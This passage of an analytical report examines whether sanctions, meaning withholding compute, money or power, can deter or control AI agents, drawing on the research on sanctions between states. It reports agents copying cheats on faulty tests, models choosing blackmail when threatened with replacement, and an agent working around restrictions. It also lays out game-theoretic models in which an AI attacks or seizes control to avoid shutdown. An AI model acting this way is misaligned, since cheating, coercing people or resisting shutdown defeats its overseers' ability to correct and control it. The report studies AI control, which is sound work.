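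Vaid then showed agents a teammate's cheat. When the team's record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% copied it. Adding one line, which said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised, lowered this to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats also cheated. A plain warning from an honest teammate had a larger effect, cutting the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 when the record gave no verdict on the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it was shown an accepted cheat, so it needed no deterrent.

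The agents in Vaid's experiments saw somebody else's cheat rejected but lost nothing themselves. In most of the experiments, a program rejected any code that failed the faulty test, including honest code. A failed cheat would have been treated no worse than honest work, so an agent risked little by trying one. The rejected cheat also showed the agent how to pass the test. Vaid's results are a serious warning about how cheating spreads after somebody catches it, but an agent that copies a rejected cheat might still stop if it could lose its own compute.

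### Threats of replacement and running out of energy

A model told it will be replaced faces something closer to a total loss. Lynch and colleagues (2025), whose study Lemieux and Abouzeid cite, put 16 models in simulated companies and threatened them with replacement. The models sometimes chose blackmail or leaked information. So a threat can change what a model does without making it behave better. The threat would count as deterrence only if the model could avert it by behaving well.

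There is less evidence on agents that run out of a resource. The most striking case comes from the simulated town, where an agent died if its energy stayed at zero for ten game hours and a recharge cost one credit. In the first study, several agents kept working but stopped recharging, and died with credits to spend. Emergence AI's original simulation shows the same pattern. Hyland-Wood and colleagues eventually added an automatic recharge to keep such agents alive.

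This is a problem for the reply to Kolt. The agents needed energy for everything they did and could afford it, but they did not act on that need. A threat to withhold energy would probably have had little effect on them. More capable agents may keep better track of what they need, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it looked for cryptocurrency.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test of whether the threat of losing a resource deters an AI agent would give the agent an ordinary goal and a resource it needs to reach that goal, then threaten to take the resource only if the agent misbehaves. The town experiment comes closest, but its main offender had little use for what it lost.

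Researchers could put agents in the position of the trading agent described earlier, which would gain $6,000 from posting false reviews but lose that gain and its whole reserve if the payment company caught it. They could give some agents a reserve of $50,000 and others $6,000, and tell each its chance of being caught. The table gives the average gain or loss from posting the reviews.

| Chance of detection | With a $50,000 reserve | With a $6,000 reserve |
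|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$3,200 | +$5,400 |
| 20% | −$5,200 | +$3,600 |
| 60% | −$27,600 | −$1,200 |

An agent that follows rules regardless of penalties would post no reviews in any of the six cases, and one that ignores threats would post them in all six. At 20%, an agent that weighs the loss of its resources would post reviews if it had $6,000 to lose but not if it had $50,000.

The agents would have to misbehave fairly often without a threat, or there would be nothing to deter. They would also need to believe that the money was real, or at least that losing it would end their task. In a comparison group, the company would freeze reserves equally often whatever the agents did, and would tell them so. If those agents posted just as few reviews, fear of losing the reserve could not explain the others' restraint. Another group would read the warning but never experience a freeze, which would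 separate the effect of the warning from that of enforcement.

The test should run long enough for sanctioned agents to continue on their remaining resources, and for new instances to take over from them. The researchers would also have to make their own count of the false reviews, in case an agent had learned to hide them from the payment company.

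## The difference between coercion and denial

The experiments on punishment tested whether AI agents changed their choices, but a sender can sometimes get the result it wants without changing the target's choice. Suppose the trading agent keeps buying counterfeit handbags. Its payment company could threaten to freeze the agent's reserve unless it stops, or could block payments to the counterfeiter. The threat is *coercion*, which means using a sanction, or the prospect of one, to make the target choose differently. Blocking the payments is *denial*, which means withholding a resource so that the target cannot do the thing, whatever it chooses.

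### Schelling, Pape and Baldwin

Scholars of war and sanctions have long made a similar distinction. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, separated brute force, which takes or blocks something by strength, from coercion, which hurts or threatens to hurt until the other side gives way. Brute force works on floods and weeds as well as armies, but coercion needs a target with something to lose. Coercion includes deterrence, which aims to keep a target from starting something (Small Wars Journal, 2025), and compellence, which aims to make it act or stop.

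The same act can serve as coercion or denial. Schelling writes that a prison meant to keep criminals off the streets succeeds by holding many of them, while one meant to frighten people out of crime succeeds when few people have to go there. A cloud company that suspended 500 misbehaving agents last month could count the suspensions as successful denial, but they would be a poor result for a threat meant to deter misbehavior.

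In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, the political scientist Robert Pape (1997) sorts economic pressure between states by its aim. Economic sanctions, in his sense, reduce a country's welfare to coerce its government into changing its political behaviour. Economic warfare weakens the whole economy to reduce military strength, and a strategic embargo withholds particular goods to prevent or delay military improvements. Pape would therefore judge the pressure of a sanction by the loss of national income, and the pressure of economic warfare by the change in military production.

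In *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, Baldwin prefers to define sanctions as trade or financial policy that a state uses to influence others, whatever the goal. He also counts the costs to a defiant target as part of a sanction's success. In an example he borrows from Schelling, someone buys a bullet and the opponent buys a bulletproof vest. If the vest was expensive, the bullet achieved something even though it hurt nobody. Pape objects that if imposing a cost is enough for success, sanctions can never fail.

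This report's definition of a sanction is closer to Baldwin's, because it covers withholding for any purpose. Pape's objection is still a good reason to decide what a sanction is for before judging whether it worked. An agent that spends half its compute getting around a block has less left for other work, and the sender may care about that. But if the harm continues, the sanction has neither coerced the agent nor denied it anything it needed to cause the harm.

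A measure works by denial if it would succeed even if the target never changed its mind, and by coercion if it depends on that change. Military writers also use "denial" for a kind of coercion in which one side convinces the other that it cannot win. In this report, blocking an agent from a website counts as denial even if the agent gives up after learning that it cannot reach the site, because the block would have worked anyway.

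### Five ways to withhold resources

The table applies the test to an agent that is posting false reviews.

| Measure | What it prevents, whatever the agent chooses | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing its compute | Work that needs more compute than it has left | Post reviews, which need very little |
| Freezing its account | Purchases from that account | Post reviews for free |
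| Cutting power to a site | Everything that runs there, once backup power ends | Run at another site |
| Refusing chips for a new training run | That training run | Everything it does now |
| Full shutdown | Everything, if no copy survives | Nothing |

Slowing an agent is a poor way to stop an activity that takes little compute. If the reviews take 2% of its compute and the cloud company halves the supply, the agent can keep posting all of them and drop some honest work instead. The slowdown could still coerce the agent. If halving its compute also halved its income and its compute bill, its monthly surplus would fall from $4,000 to $2,000. The slowdown would have to last three months to cost the agent the $6,000 that the reviews bring in.

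Freezing the account puts much more at stake, because the agent has $50,000 in reserve. The freeze works as denial only if the agent needs that money to do harm, for example to pay people to write the reviews. Even then, the agent may find a free substitute, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it could not pay for a phone number.

An agent that isn't running cannot decide to comply, so a power cut or a full shutdown can influence the agent's choices only beforehand, as a threat, or afterwards, if the agent runs again and expects a repeat. While the agent is off, the measure is pure denial, though other agents might learn from seeing it happen.

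A sender that refuses chips for a training run usually wants to prevent a more capable model from being built. Nobody can coerce a model that doesn't exist yet, so the refusal has to work by denial. It resembles Pape's strategic embargo, as do export controls on AI chips, although those target states. But if an existing AI system cares about the training run, perhaps because it expects its successor to pursue the same goal, the sender could use the refusal to bargain with it.

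Anthropic's suspension of live internet access, announced in October 2026, is an example of denial. A model that cannot reach the Philadelphia police site cannot submit a false tip there, however persistent it is. Anthropic did not have to persuade Claude of anything, or even know why it kept working around restrictions. Denial works only if the cut-off is real, unlike the one described in Mythos 5's prompt. The suspension covers only evaluations, so it does not restrict the agents that Anthropic's customers run on the open web.

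### What coercion and denial need

Coercion needs a target that understands the demand, believes the threat and trusts that compliance will bring relief. An agent told to "stop manipulating reviews" might misunderstand the demand, delete its false reviews and start paying customers for favourable ones. It might understand the demand but think the threat is simulated, or expect to lose its money whether or not it complies. Schelling writes that the prospect of certain death may stun a person, "but it gives him no choice".

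A bargain also requires that the sanction be worse for the target than compliance, and that the sender prefer compliance to hurting the target.

Denial needs only an effective cut-off, so it works on agents that would ignore a threat. Schelling points out that a driver cannot win the right of way from an unmanned vehicle by threatening a collision, though a bulldozer could push it aside. In the simulated town, the agents that stopped recharging were much like the unmanned vehicle, because withholding energy would have stopped them even if threatening to do so would not.

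Denial cannot make a target help. As Schelling writes, "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." Suppose an agent has stolen medical records and hidden copies of them on rented servers. Cutting its power prevents further thefts but does not reveal where the copies are. A sender who needs that information has to offer the agent something in return, which may be only an end to the sanction.

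Coercion also requires more warning than denial. A threat must reach its target in time to affect the target's decision, while a cut-off often works best as a surprise, because an agent with a week's notice could move its money or start copies elsewhere. A sender that threatens first and cuts off later has to accept some of that risk.

### Iraq in the 1990s

The sanctions on Iraq combined coercion and denial for more than a decade. On 6 August 1990, four days after the invasion of Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Council kept most of the embargo and tied it to disarmament. *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq* (Cortright and Lopez, 1999) notes that the Council's resolution set eight criteria for Iraq to meet before the sanctions would end. On paper, this was coercion, because Iraq could end the sanctions by complying.

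Some of the officials responsible had denial in mind. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush, recalled that the aim was "to prevent Hussein from threatening the region", in an article reposted by CASI, a British group that campaigned against the sanctions. The UN's handling of Iraq's oil money fits this description. Under a 1996 agreement, Iraq could sell a limited amount of oil, but the proceeds went into an account it did not control, and a UN committee had to approve most purchases individually, so Iraq was not free to spend the money on weapons. A payment company could treat an AI agent similarly, letting it trade but checking what it buys.

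US forces invaded Iraq in 2003 and found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Lopez and Cortright (2004) concluded that sanctions had worked, because they helped destroy Iraq's war machine and its capacity to produce such weapons. The University of Notre Dame's *Iraqi sanctions worked, Kroc scholars report in Foreign Affairs* lists the gains the two scholars claim. By their account, the sanctions blocked imports of vital materials and kept Iraq from rebuilding its defences, which is denial. The sanctions also pushed Iraq to accept inspections and make concessions over its border with Kuwait, which is coercion.

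The sanctions did not lead Iraq to comply more widely. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) gives a much less favourable account, in which Iraq did not give inspectors the full access the ceasefire required and went on committing atrocities against its own people. The United States kept the sanctions in place to coerce Iraq during a humanitarian crisis that war damage had helped cause. On this view, a policy that limited Iraq's weapons could still be a bad one.

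The case for denial is fairly strong, but its effect is hard to isolate. An embargo on missile parts works whether or not a dictator still wants missiles. But bombing and UN inspectors destroyed some of Iraq's weapons, and Iraq may have given up others in the hope of ending the sanctions, which would be a success for coercion. The empty stockpiles of 2003 are consistent with all of these explanations.

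Coercion also became more difficult because relief became hard to believe in. Saddam Hussein's inner circle still discussed how to get the sanctions lifted in the years before 1998. By then, the Clinton administration had made it known that it wanted him removed and that sanctions would stay as long as he ruled, so he could no longer expect much in return for complying. Full compliance might also have put him in danger, because inspectors had asked for access to buildings and information belonging to his personal security apparatus.

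Cortright and Lopez called for suspending the sanctions in 1999 because the harm to Iraqis and to the UN far outweighed the current gains. This is compatible with their later praise, since a sanction can achieve a good deal and then stop being useful. James Rubin, the Clinton administration's former State Department spokesman, thought that lifting the sanctions would have been too risky given Saddam's record. His view makes sense for denial, which has to continue as long as the target remains dangerous, but coercion requires the sender to stop when the target complies. A sender that wants both from one sanction will at some point have to choose between keeping it after the target has complied and lifting it while the target is still dangerous.

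### An AI that expects to be shut down

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that some AI systems would be in a position like Saddam's from the start. They model a conflict between two players, "humans" and "AIs". The AI player has goals that people do not share, can reason strategically and is moderately powerful, so it might escape human control but could also lose. They consider today's systems too weak for this model to apply because people can reliably control them, though their example, GPT-4, is several generations old.

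Each player chooses to attack or ignore the other. Human attacks include shutdown, retraining and total control. An AI attack is anything that might stop people from pursuing their own goals. An attack by either side is meant to disable the other permanently, since a weaker attack would invite retaliation. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
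| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same holds for people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

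Salib and Goldstein think people would attack AIs for ordinary commercial reasons. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, and the law lets the owner switch. The owner gets the benefit of a shutdown, while everybody shares the risk that the AI fights back.

They conclude that legal penalties would not deter such an AI. It already expects people to shut it down or change its goals, so a threat of further punishment "adds no marginal disincentive". They cite the economist George Stigler, who made the same point about capital punishment. If the penalty for robbery is hanging, a robber faces no further punishment for killing the witness.

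The AI's expected payoff of 1,000 from mutual attack could come from a one-in-five chance of winning 5,000 and otherwise getting nothing. An AI that waits for shutdown also gets nothing, so it would be no worse off if it fought and lost.

### Graduated sanctions and relief

The argument about penalties holds only if the AI expects to be shut down even when it behaves. This is the limiting case of the earlier trade-or-steal calculation, in which an agent sure to lose its resources had nothing to gain by trading. If good behaviour reliably protects the AI, it has a lot to lose, so penalties can deter it.

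Relief alone would not be enough in Salib and Goldstein's game, however. An AI that knew people would leave it alone would still attack, because a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to it and peace is worth only 3,000. People must also be able to respond to an attack in time. Suppose they watch the AI closely enough that an attack always meets resistance and is worth only 1,000, and they promise to leave the AI alone if it does not attack. If the AI thinks they will keep the promise with probability *r*, not attacking is worth 3,000*r*, so it will hold back if *r* is more than one third. This variation is not in the paper but uses its payoffs. It suggests that a fairly doubtful promise could be enough as long as surprise attacks fail.

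Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their results depend on the payoffs and that other games could describe the conflict. For instance, if a surprise attack were worth less than 3,000 to either side, mutual peace would also be stable.

*Graduated sanctions* can make the promise of relief more believable. The sender starts with a small penalty, increases it if the target continues, and reverses it when the target complies. Suppose the trading agent earns $6,000 a month from false reviews. The payment company could freeze $10,000 of the reserve after the first month, another $15,000 after the second and the remaining $25,000 after the third, and release the money after three honest months. At every stage, the agent would put more money at risk by continuing for another month than the $6,000 it would earn. If the company instead confiscated all $50,000 for the first offence, it would have nothing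 left to threaten the agent with.

Starting small also gives the agent some reason to believe later promises about $50,000, if the company releases the first $10,000 when it said it would. The company would have to take back the $6,000 as well, or the agent could offend, wait and collect its reserve. Mild first steps are dangerous when a single offence could do irreversible harm or put the agent beyond the sender's reach.

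Salib and Goldstein consider a related promise, a legal right for AIs not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Under this right, people could still make an AI work for them. In their example, an AI that obeys then gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by attacking. People get 3,500 from its work, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. With these payoffs, the AI obeys and nobody attacks.

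They reject this solution for two reasons. It is fragile, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000, so the total must exceed 4,000. In the first game, people get 5,000 by attacking an AI that does not resist, and the right transfers 1,500 of this to the AI. If that attack were worth 3,999, no transfer could satisfy both sides. The promise is also hard to believe, because the more generous it is, the more people lose by keeping it. If people expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to break it while they still can.

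These are good objections to relying on one large promise to a powerful AI, but they are weaker against small, repeated promises. Returning a customer's own $10,000 costs a payment company little, and the agent can check whether the company did so last time. Salib and Goldstein use similar reasoning to support giving AIs rights to own property and make contracts, which would allow many small trades instead of a single unenforceable peace treaty.

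Companies routinely retire models, which makes relief harder to promise. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT. But an agent whose goal is to keep a shop running may not need its current model to last. If a newer model can take over the shop and its reserve, the sender can promise to protect both, and the agent would still have something to lose.

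### When preparing for denial provokes the target

A sender will often want denial as a fallback in case coercion fails, but preparing for denial can make coercion harder. If people build the means to cut off an AI and seem likely to use them whatever it does, the AI has less reason to comply and more reason to act first.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* includes a model that shows how large this effect could be. An AI earns a reward of 1 at each step for as long as it runs. While it cooperates, people shut it down with probability *p* at each step, regardless of what it has done. It can instead seize control, which always succeeds, costs *C* once and ends the risk of shutdown. The AI discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, so with γ = 0.99 a reward one step away is worth 99% as much as one now. The values of the two choices are

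- cooperating: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))
- seizing control: γ / (1 − γ) − *C*

With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI seizes control if doing so costs less than about 49. In the same formulas, a 0.1% chance of shutdown lowers this threshold to about 8, and a 5% chance raises it to about 82. The more likely shutdown seems, the more a takeover must cost to keep the AI cooperating. If people would never shut down an AI that cooperates, cooperating is worth 100, which is more than seizing control is worth even if a takeover costs nothing.

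The assumption that a takeover always succeeds is extreme, and it leaves out the main benefit of preparation. A cut-off that the AI cannot reach or disable makes acting first harder and less likely to work, which can raise *C* in the model, but it also makes shutdown easier, which can raise *p*. Whether it makes the AI safer depends on which effect is larger, and on whether people can tie shutdown to misbehaviour convincingly enough to keep *p* low for an AI that cooperates.

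There is some experimental evidence of this danger. When Lynch and colleagues threatened models with replacement in simulated companies, some responded with blackmail. The models had learned of the plan before it took effect, which gave them a reason to interfere and time to do it. An AI would be in the same position if a data-centre operator announced a new emergency power switch months before the switch worked. It would know that shutdown was becoming easier and could still try to prevent the installation.

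## How often sanctions between states succeed

Salib and Goldstein's payoffs are assumptions about how a target would choose. Governments have sanctioned one another for more than a century, and several groups of researchers have counted how often the target gave in. Their figures range from about 5% to more than 50%. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that believers in sanctions and sceptics both cite the same study.

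### What counts as a success

In the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues cover 174 cases between 1914 and 2000. They split some cases by target, goal or phase, which gives 204 outcomes. They score each outcome from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiply the two scores. They count a result of 9 or more as a success, which requires at least a 3 on both scales. A 9 means "a modest contribution to a goal that was partly realized". By this standard, 70 of the 204 outcomes (34%) were successes. Senders achieved much of what they wanted in 54% of outcomes, so in about a fifth they did so but sanctions contributed little.

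Pape re-examined the 40 successes in the second edition, which covered 115 cases. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and if there was no more credible explanation for the concession. He found that force explained 18 of the 40 better than sanctions did. In 8 the target conceded nothing significant, 6 were ordinary commercial disputes and 3 could not be classified. That left 5 successes in 115 cases, or about 4%. Some of these corrections are hard to dispute. For example, the study had credited sanctions with making Greece back down in 1925, but the League of Nations had rejected sanctions in favour of a show of naval force.

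However, Pape's recount was likely to lower the rate, because he looked for mistakes among the claimed successes but not for missed successes among the failures. He also argued that 30 of the 115 cases did not belong in the count. Without them, his figure is 5 successes in 85 cases, or 6%.

Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the study, replied that she and her colleagues had claimed only that sanctions contributed to these outcomes, not that they caused them. Pape defended his recount in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). The two were partly answering different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions can replace force, so cases settled mainly by military force did not help answer his question. A sender that can also retrain an AI system, or monitor it more closely, may care more about whether a sanction helps. But if the threat of losing compute is supposed to be enough on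 its own to make a misaligned agent behave, the relevant successes are those that meet Pape's standard, and he found very few.

Pape's figure leaves out economic warfare, so it is no guide to how often denial works.

Baldwin objected to calling any success rate low without comparing it to the alternatives. Estimates of how often states succeed by starting a war range from 40% to 72%. He complained that such studies often ignore the costs of the wars. In *Understanding economic sanctions*, Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2021) compare sanctions with doing nothing, which they expect to succeed about 0% of the time. By that standard, they think a 30% success rate is quite good.

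The Global Sanctions Database, the largest collection of cases, covers 1,547 from 1950 to 2023. It classes each one as a total success, a partial success, a negotiated settlement, a failure or still in place. Results vary with the goal of the sanctions, and the most common goal is defending human rights, with 455 cases. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) report in *Economic Sanctions* that about 40% of these ended in total or partial success, 5% in a settlement and 15% in failure, while about 40% are still in place. Roughly two thirds of the human rights cases that have ended were therefore successes.

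The two-thirds figure is probably too high. The database relies on public documents and official announcements by the senders, and a government that wants to lift a sanction has an incentive to announce that it worked. The unfinished cases also include targets that have held out for years. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues, 2020), which covers an earlier release with 729 cases, classed almost half of sanctions up to the mid-1960s as failures but almost none in recent years, when a large share had yet to end. *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives about 40% as the consensus success rate in the literature.

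### Threats that nobody had to carry out

Most of these cases begin when a government imposes a sanction. This leaves out many threats that worked, because a government has no reason to punish a target that has already given in.

Suppose a government threatens 100 others with sanctions, and 40 of them back down. It sanctions the remaining 60, and 15 of those give in later. A researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 25% (15 of 60), although the government got its way in 55 of the 100 cases.

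These numbers are invented, but the real ones are similar. The political scientists Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi updated a dataset that records both threatened and imposed sanctions between 1945 and 2005. According to a 2024 survey by Felbermayr and colleagues, the results show that about a quarter of imposed sanctions succeed, but that targets change their policies in over half of all cases when threats are included. Sanctions can also work before anyone threatens them. A government considering a nuclear weapons test can expect sanctions, and may drop the idea for that reason.

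A target that expects to give in eventually can avoid the sanction by giving in when threatened, while a target that means to hold out will ignore the threat. Sanctions are therefore imposed mostly on targets that mean to hold out. But some targets that would give in under sanctions wait to see whether the sender is bluffing. The sender has to carry out some threats to keep the others believable, so a sanction that fails can still be worth imposing.

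Selection might also help explain a puzzle that Felbermayr and colleagues describe in their 2021 paper. American threats work more often than European ones, but once sanctions are in place, European ones work more often. If American threats persuade the easier targets to give in, the United States is left imposing sanctions on the harder ones. They do not offer this explanation, though they argue that costs alone cannot account for the pattern.

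The figure of over half may overstate how well threats work, since some targets would have changed course anyway. The selection problem still matters for anyone who sanctions AI agents. A cloud company's records would list the agents it suspended, but not those that stayed honest because they might be suspended. If most suspended agents reoffended, the company could easily abandon a policy that was working on the rest. The simulated town showed a similar pattern: Anchor incurred nearly all the sanctions and kept offending, while the other agents may have been deterred.

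### Small demands and large ones

In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, the success rate of sanctions varies greatly with the size of the demand. The last column of the table gives a demand on the trading agent that may be comparable.

| Sender's goal | Success rate | A comparable demand on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 51% of 43 | Stop posting false reviews |
| A change of regime | 31% of 80 | Let another model take over the business |
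| An end to a minor military adventure | 21% of 19 | Call off an attack on a rival's website |
| A weaker military | 31% of 29 | Give up the means to attack anyone |
| Another major change, such as giving up territory | 30% of 33 | Hand half the business to a rival |

The successes that Pape confirmed in his recount are mostly small. The Soviet Union released six British nationals accused of spying, Canada agreed not to move its embassy in Israel, and El Salvador agreed not to release three prisoners. Pape suggests that sanctions should work best when the dispute does not involve the target's territory, security or wealth, or its government's hold on power.

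The 31% success rate for regime change probably overstates how often sanctions succeed against a government fighting for its survival. The second edition claimed 11 successes in destabilising governments. Pape rejected 10 of them and could not decide about the eleventh, in which South Africa crippled Lesotho's economy and also raided its territory. In five of the 10 cases he rejected, the government fell in a coup sponsored by the United States.

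A demand that an AI agent accept shutdown, or retraining towards different goals, belongs in this class. If the agent cares about its current goals, it would lose at least as much by complying as the sanction could take from it. By contrast, the trading agent could stop posting false reviews and still keep its business, its reserve and most of its income. A demand that the agent let people monitor it is harder to classify, because monitoring can threaten more than it appears to. Iraq resisted inspections partly because they came close to Saddam Hussein's personal security arrangements.

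Withholding trade cannot remove a foreign government that would rather stay in power and be poor, so the sender may need an army. People who control an AI agent's chips can shut it down without its agreement, as long as it has nowhere else to run. The poor record of sanctions aimed at regime change is therefore a good reason not to rely on coercion for similar demands on AI agents, but it is not evidence against denying them the resources they need to run.

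### Cost, speed and joint action

Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its gross national product, the yearly income of everyone in the country, while failed sanctions cost 1.6%. They left Iraq out of these averages because its losses were so extreme. Iraq lost 48% of its national product and still did not give way. Pape found no statistically significant link between a target's losses and success in his recoded cases. Felbermayr and colleagues' 2024 survey suggests that these results can be reconciled if a target's losses matter only relative to what it would give up by complying.

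An AI agent can lose far more than 3.3%. If the payment company froze the trading agent's $50,000 reserve, the agent would lose the equivalent of about 30% of what it makes in a year after paying for stock. If the cloud company ended the rental, the agent would also lose all of its future income, unless it could rent elsewhere. A large loss is the condition that an AI target meets most easily, and it makes sanctions look promising for modest demands. For demands that threaten the agent's goals, Iraq is a reason to doubt that even a huge loss would be enough.

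A high cost to the target is more useful if the sender loses little, but the sender's losses differed little between successful and failed sanctions. On Hufbauer and colleagues' scale, where 1 is a net gain to the sender and 4 a major loss, successes average 1.9 and failures 2.0. The typical sender's economy was about 105 times as large as the target's, yet a wider gap did not make success more likely. A cloud company's size relative to its customers is therefore, on its own, little reason to expect its sanctions to succeed.

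Hufbauer and colleagues advise senders to impose the full sanction quickly, because gradual pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers and allies. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average, and failed ones lasted 8.4. This is weak evidence for acting quickly, since senders can lift a sanction once it works but may keep a failing one in place for years. The advice also conflicts with the case for graduated sanctions, and the conflict could be sharp for an AI agent. If the payment company froze the trading agent's reserve in three monthly steps, the agent would have plenty of time to move its new earnings elsewhere.

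The value of joint action depends on the demand. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, senders that wanted to weaken a military or force another major change had more international cooperation in successes than in failures. Senders with modest demands had slightly less in successes than in failures. Both surveys by Felbermayr and colleagues review later work, which finds that joint sanctions are more successful overall. The same distinction plausibly applies to AI agents. A single cloud company may be able to stop an agent's false reviews, because the agent would rather give them up than change suppliers. An agent facing a demand that it give up its goals would try every other supplier, so the sender would need those suppliers to join in.

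None of these conditions predicts outcomes very well. Drury's *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* (1998) reanalysed the second edition's data and found that most of the conditions recommended there made no statistically significant difference. In Hufbauer and colleagues' own regressions for the third edition, a modest goal, a high cost to the target and a democratic target each made success significantly more likely, and friendly relations beforehand had a weaker effect. Joint action and the amount of prior trade had no significant effect on their measure of success. Even with all the conditions included, the regressions explained at most about a quarter of the difference between successes and failures.

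### Drezner's paradox

Relations before the dispute affect success more than the volume of trade does. Hufbauer and colleagues judged sanctions successful in 46% of cases where the sender and target had been on cordial terms, 33% where relations were neutral and 19% where they were hostile. Seven of the nine successes against hostile targets also involved military force or the threat of it. Sanctions succeeded more often between friendly states than between hostile ones for all five types of goal, so smaller demands between friendly states cannot be the whole explanation.

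*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) begins with two cases from the early 1990s. The UN sanctions on Iraq had nearly universal support and destroyed about half of Iraq's economy, but produced no significant concessions by themselves. At about the same time, the United States refused Israel $10 billion in loan guarantees until it stopped building new settlements in the occupied territories. The United States acted alone, threatened no force and imposed a much smaller cost. Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, refused and lost the 1992 election, and the new government agreed to a freeze.

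Drezner explains the difference by how much future conflict each side expects. A concession may give the sender something to use in the next dispute, and it shows that the target gives in under pressure. Both effects matter a great deal between rivals but little between allies, who expect few serious disputes.

In an invented example, a target would lose 10 if sanctioned. If it complied, it would lose 4 now and another 1 in every later dispute with the sender. If the target expects three more disputes, it would lose 7 by complying, so it gives in. If it expects ten, it would lose 14 by complying, so it accepts the sanction, even though the sender can hurt it no less than before.

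The sender's calculation runs the other way. It may welcome a dispute that weakens a rival, even at some cost to itself, while it will disrupt trade with an ally only when the ally would lose much more than it would. Drezner's model therefore predicts four outcomes:

| | Few future conflicts expected | Many future conflicts expected |
|---|---|---|
| **Target would lose much more than sender** | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
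| **Target would lose only slightly more** | Sender does not try | Minor concessions |

The paradox in Drezner's title is that senders are keenest to sanction their rivals but gain least from doing so. This may explain why sanctions have such a poor reputation, since the famous cases are mostly between enemies. Felbermayr and colleagues (2021) point out that Drezner takes states' expectations of future conflict as given and does not explain how they form.

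For AI systems, expectations may be the hardest condition to meet. People will most want to sanction an AI they think is hostile, and that AI has the most reason to expect further conflict. An advanced system that expects people to keep raising their demands, from monitoring to retraining to shutdown, could refuse even the first one. The trading agent's position is closer to an ally's. It will still need the payment company next year, and the company doesn't want to take over the agent's business. If the company asks only for honest reviews, and has asked for nothing else in the past, the agent loses little by agreeing.

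On Drezner's account, a short-lived instance should be easy to sanction because it has almost no future disputes to worry about, though it also has little to lose. But a sender that learns what makes one instance give in has a good idea of what would work on thousands of others running the same model. If an agent cared about those copies, it would have a reason to hold out that an ordinary ally lacks.

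### What states have and AI agents may lack

The American pressure on Israel worked partly through an election. Many theories of sanctions also depend on political pressure inside the target state, as Felbermayr and colleagues explain in their 2021 paper. Narrow sanctions are supposed to hurt people with influence over the government, and broad ones are supposed to make the population demand a change. Research cited in their 2024 survey finds that targets comply more often when they are more democratic, more equal or more politically volatile.

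Sanctions succeeded in 47% of cases against democracies and 28% of cases against autocracies. This difference offers little guidance about AI agents, because an agent has no voters, opposition party or generals who might turn against it. Its owner is the nearest equivalent, but pressuring the owner fails if the owner has lost control of the agent or if the agent has no owner.

Without politics, some of the reasons sanctions fail also disappear. Pape blames nationalism, which leads people to endure hardship rather than give in to foreigners, and says rulers can shift the burden onto others. When the UN sanctioned Rhodesia, which a white minority ruled, black people's incomes fell while white people's standard of living rose. The trading agent cannot shift the burden this way, because the money is lost by the business it is trying to run. An agent that directs a hundred sub-agents could cut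 their compute before its own, but it would lose the work they do for it.

States also seem to bargain less carefully than theorists assume. In work that Felbermayr and colleagues introduce in the 2021 paper, Morgan and Kobayashi tested predictions from a formal model in which each side watches the other's costs and signals, and found virtually no evidence that governments did so. AI agents might come closer to the model, although experiments suggest that their ability to reason ahead varies widely. An agent that reasoned like Thompson's would give in to credible threats more reliably than states do, and be better at spotting threats that would hurt the sender too much to carry out.

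A government sees only a few comparable disputes in a generation, and each may last for years. A payment company with thousands of agents as customers could vary the size of a freeze and measure the effect on false reviews within weeks. The company could not learn how to deter an agent from escaping human control this way, because it would have few cases to study and might not get a second chance after a failure.

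## Evasion, substitution and black markets

The trading agent's losses have so far been calculated as if it could not replace what the sender withholds. Sanctioned countries usually replace at least some of it, at a price. A target's *outside option* is what it can still get from others, or make itself, once the sender withholds supply. A better outside option leaves the sender with less leverage.

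A target can trade through third countries that ignore the sanction, make a substitute at home, or buy and sell illegally. States have done all three on a large scale, and in the past few years Chinese AI developers have done all three to get compute.

### Third countries, synthetic fuel and old tankers

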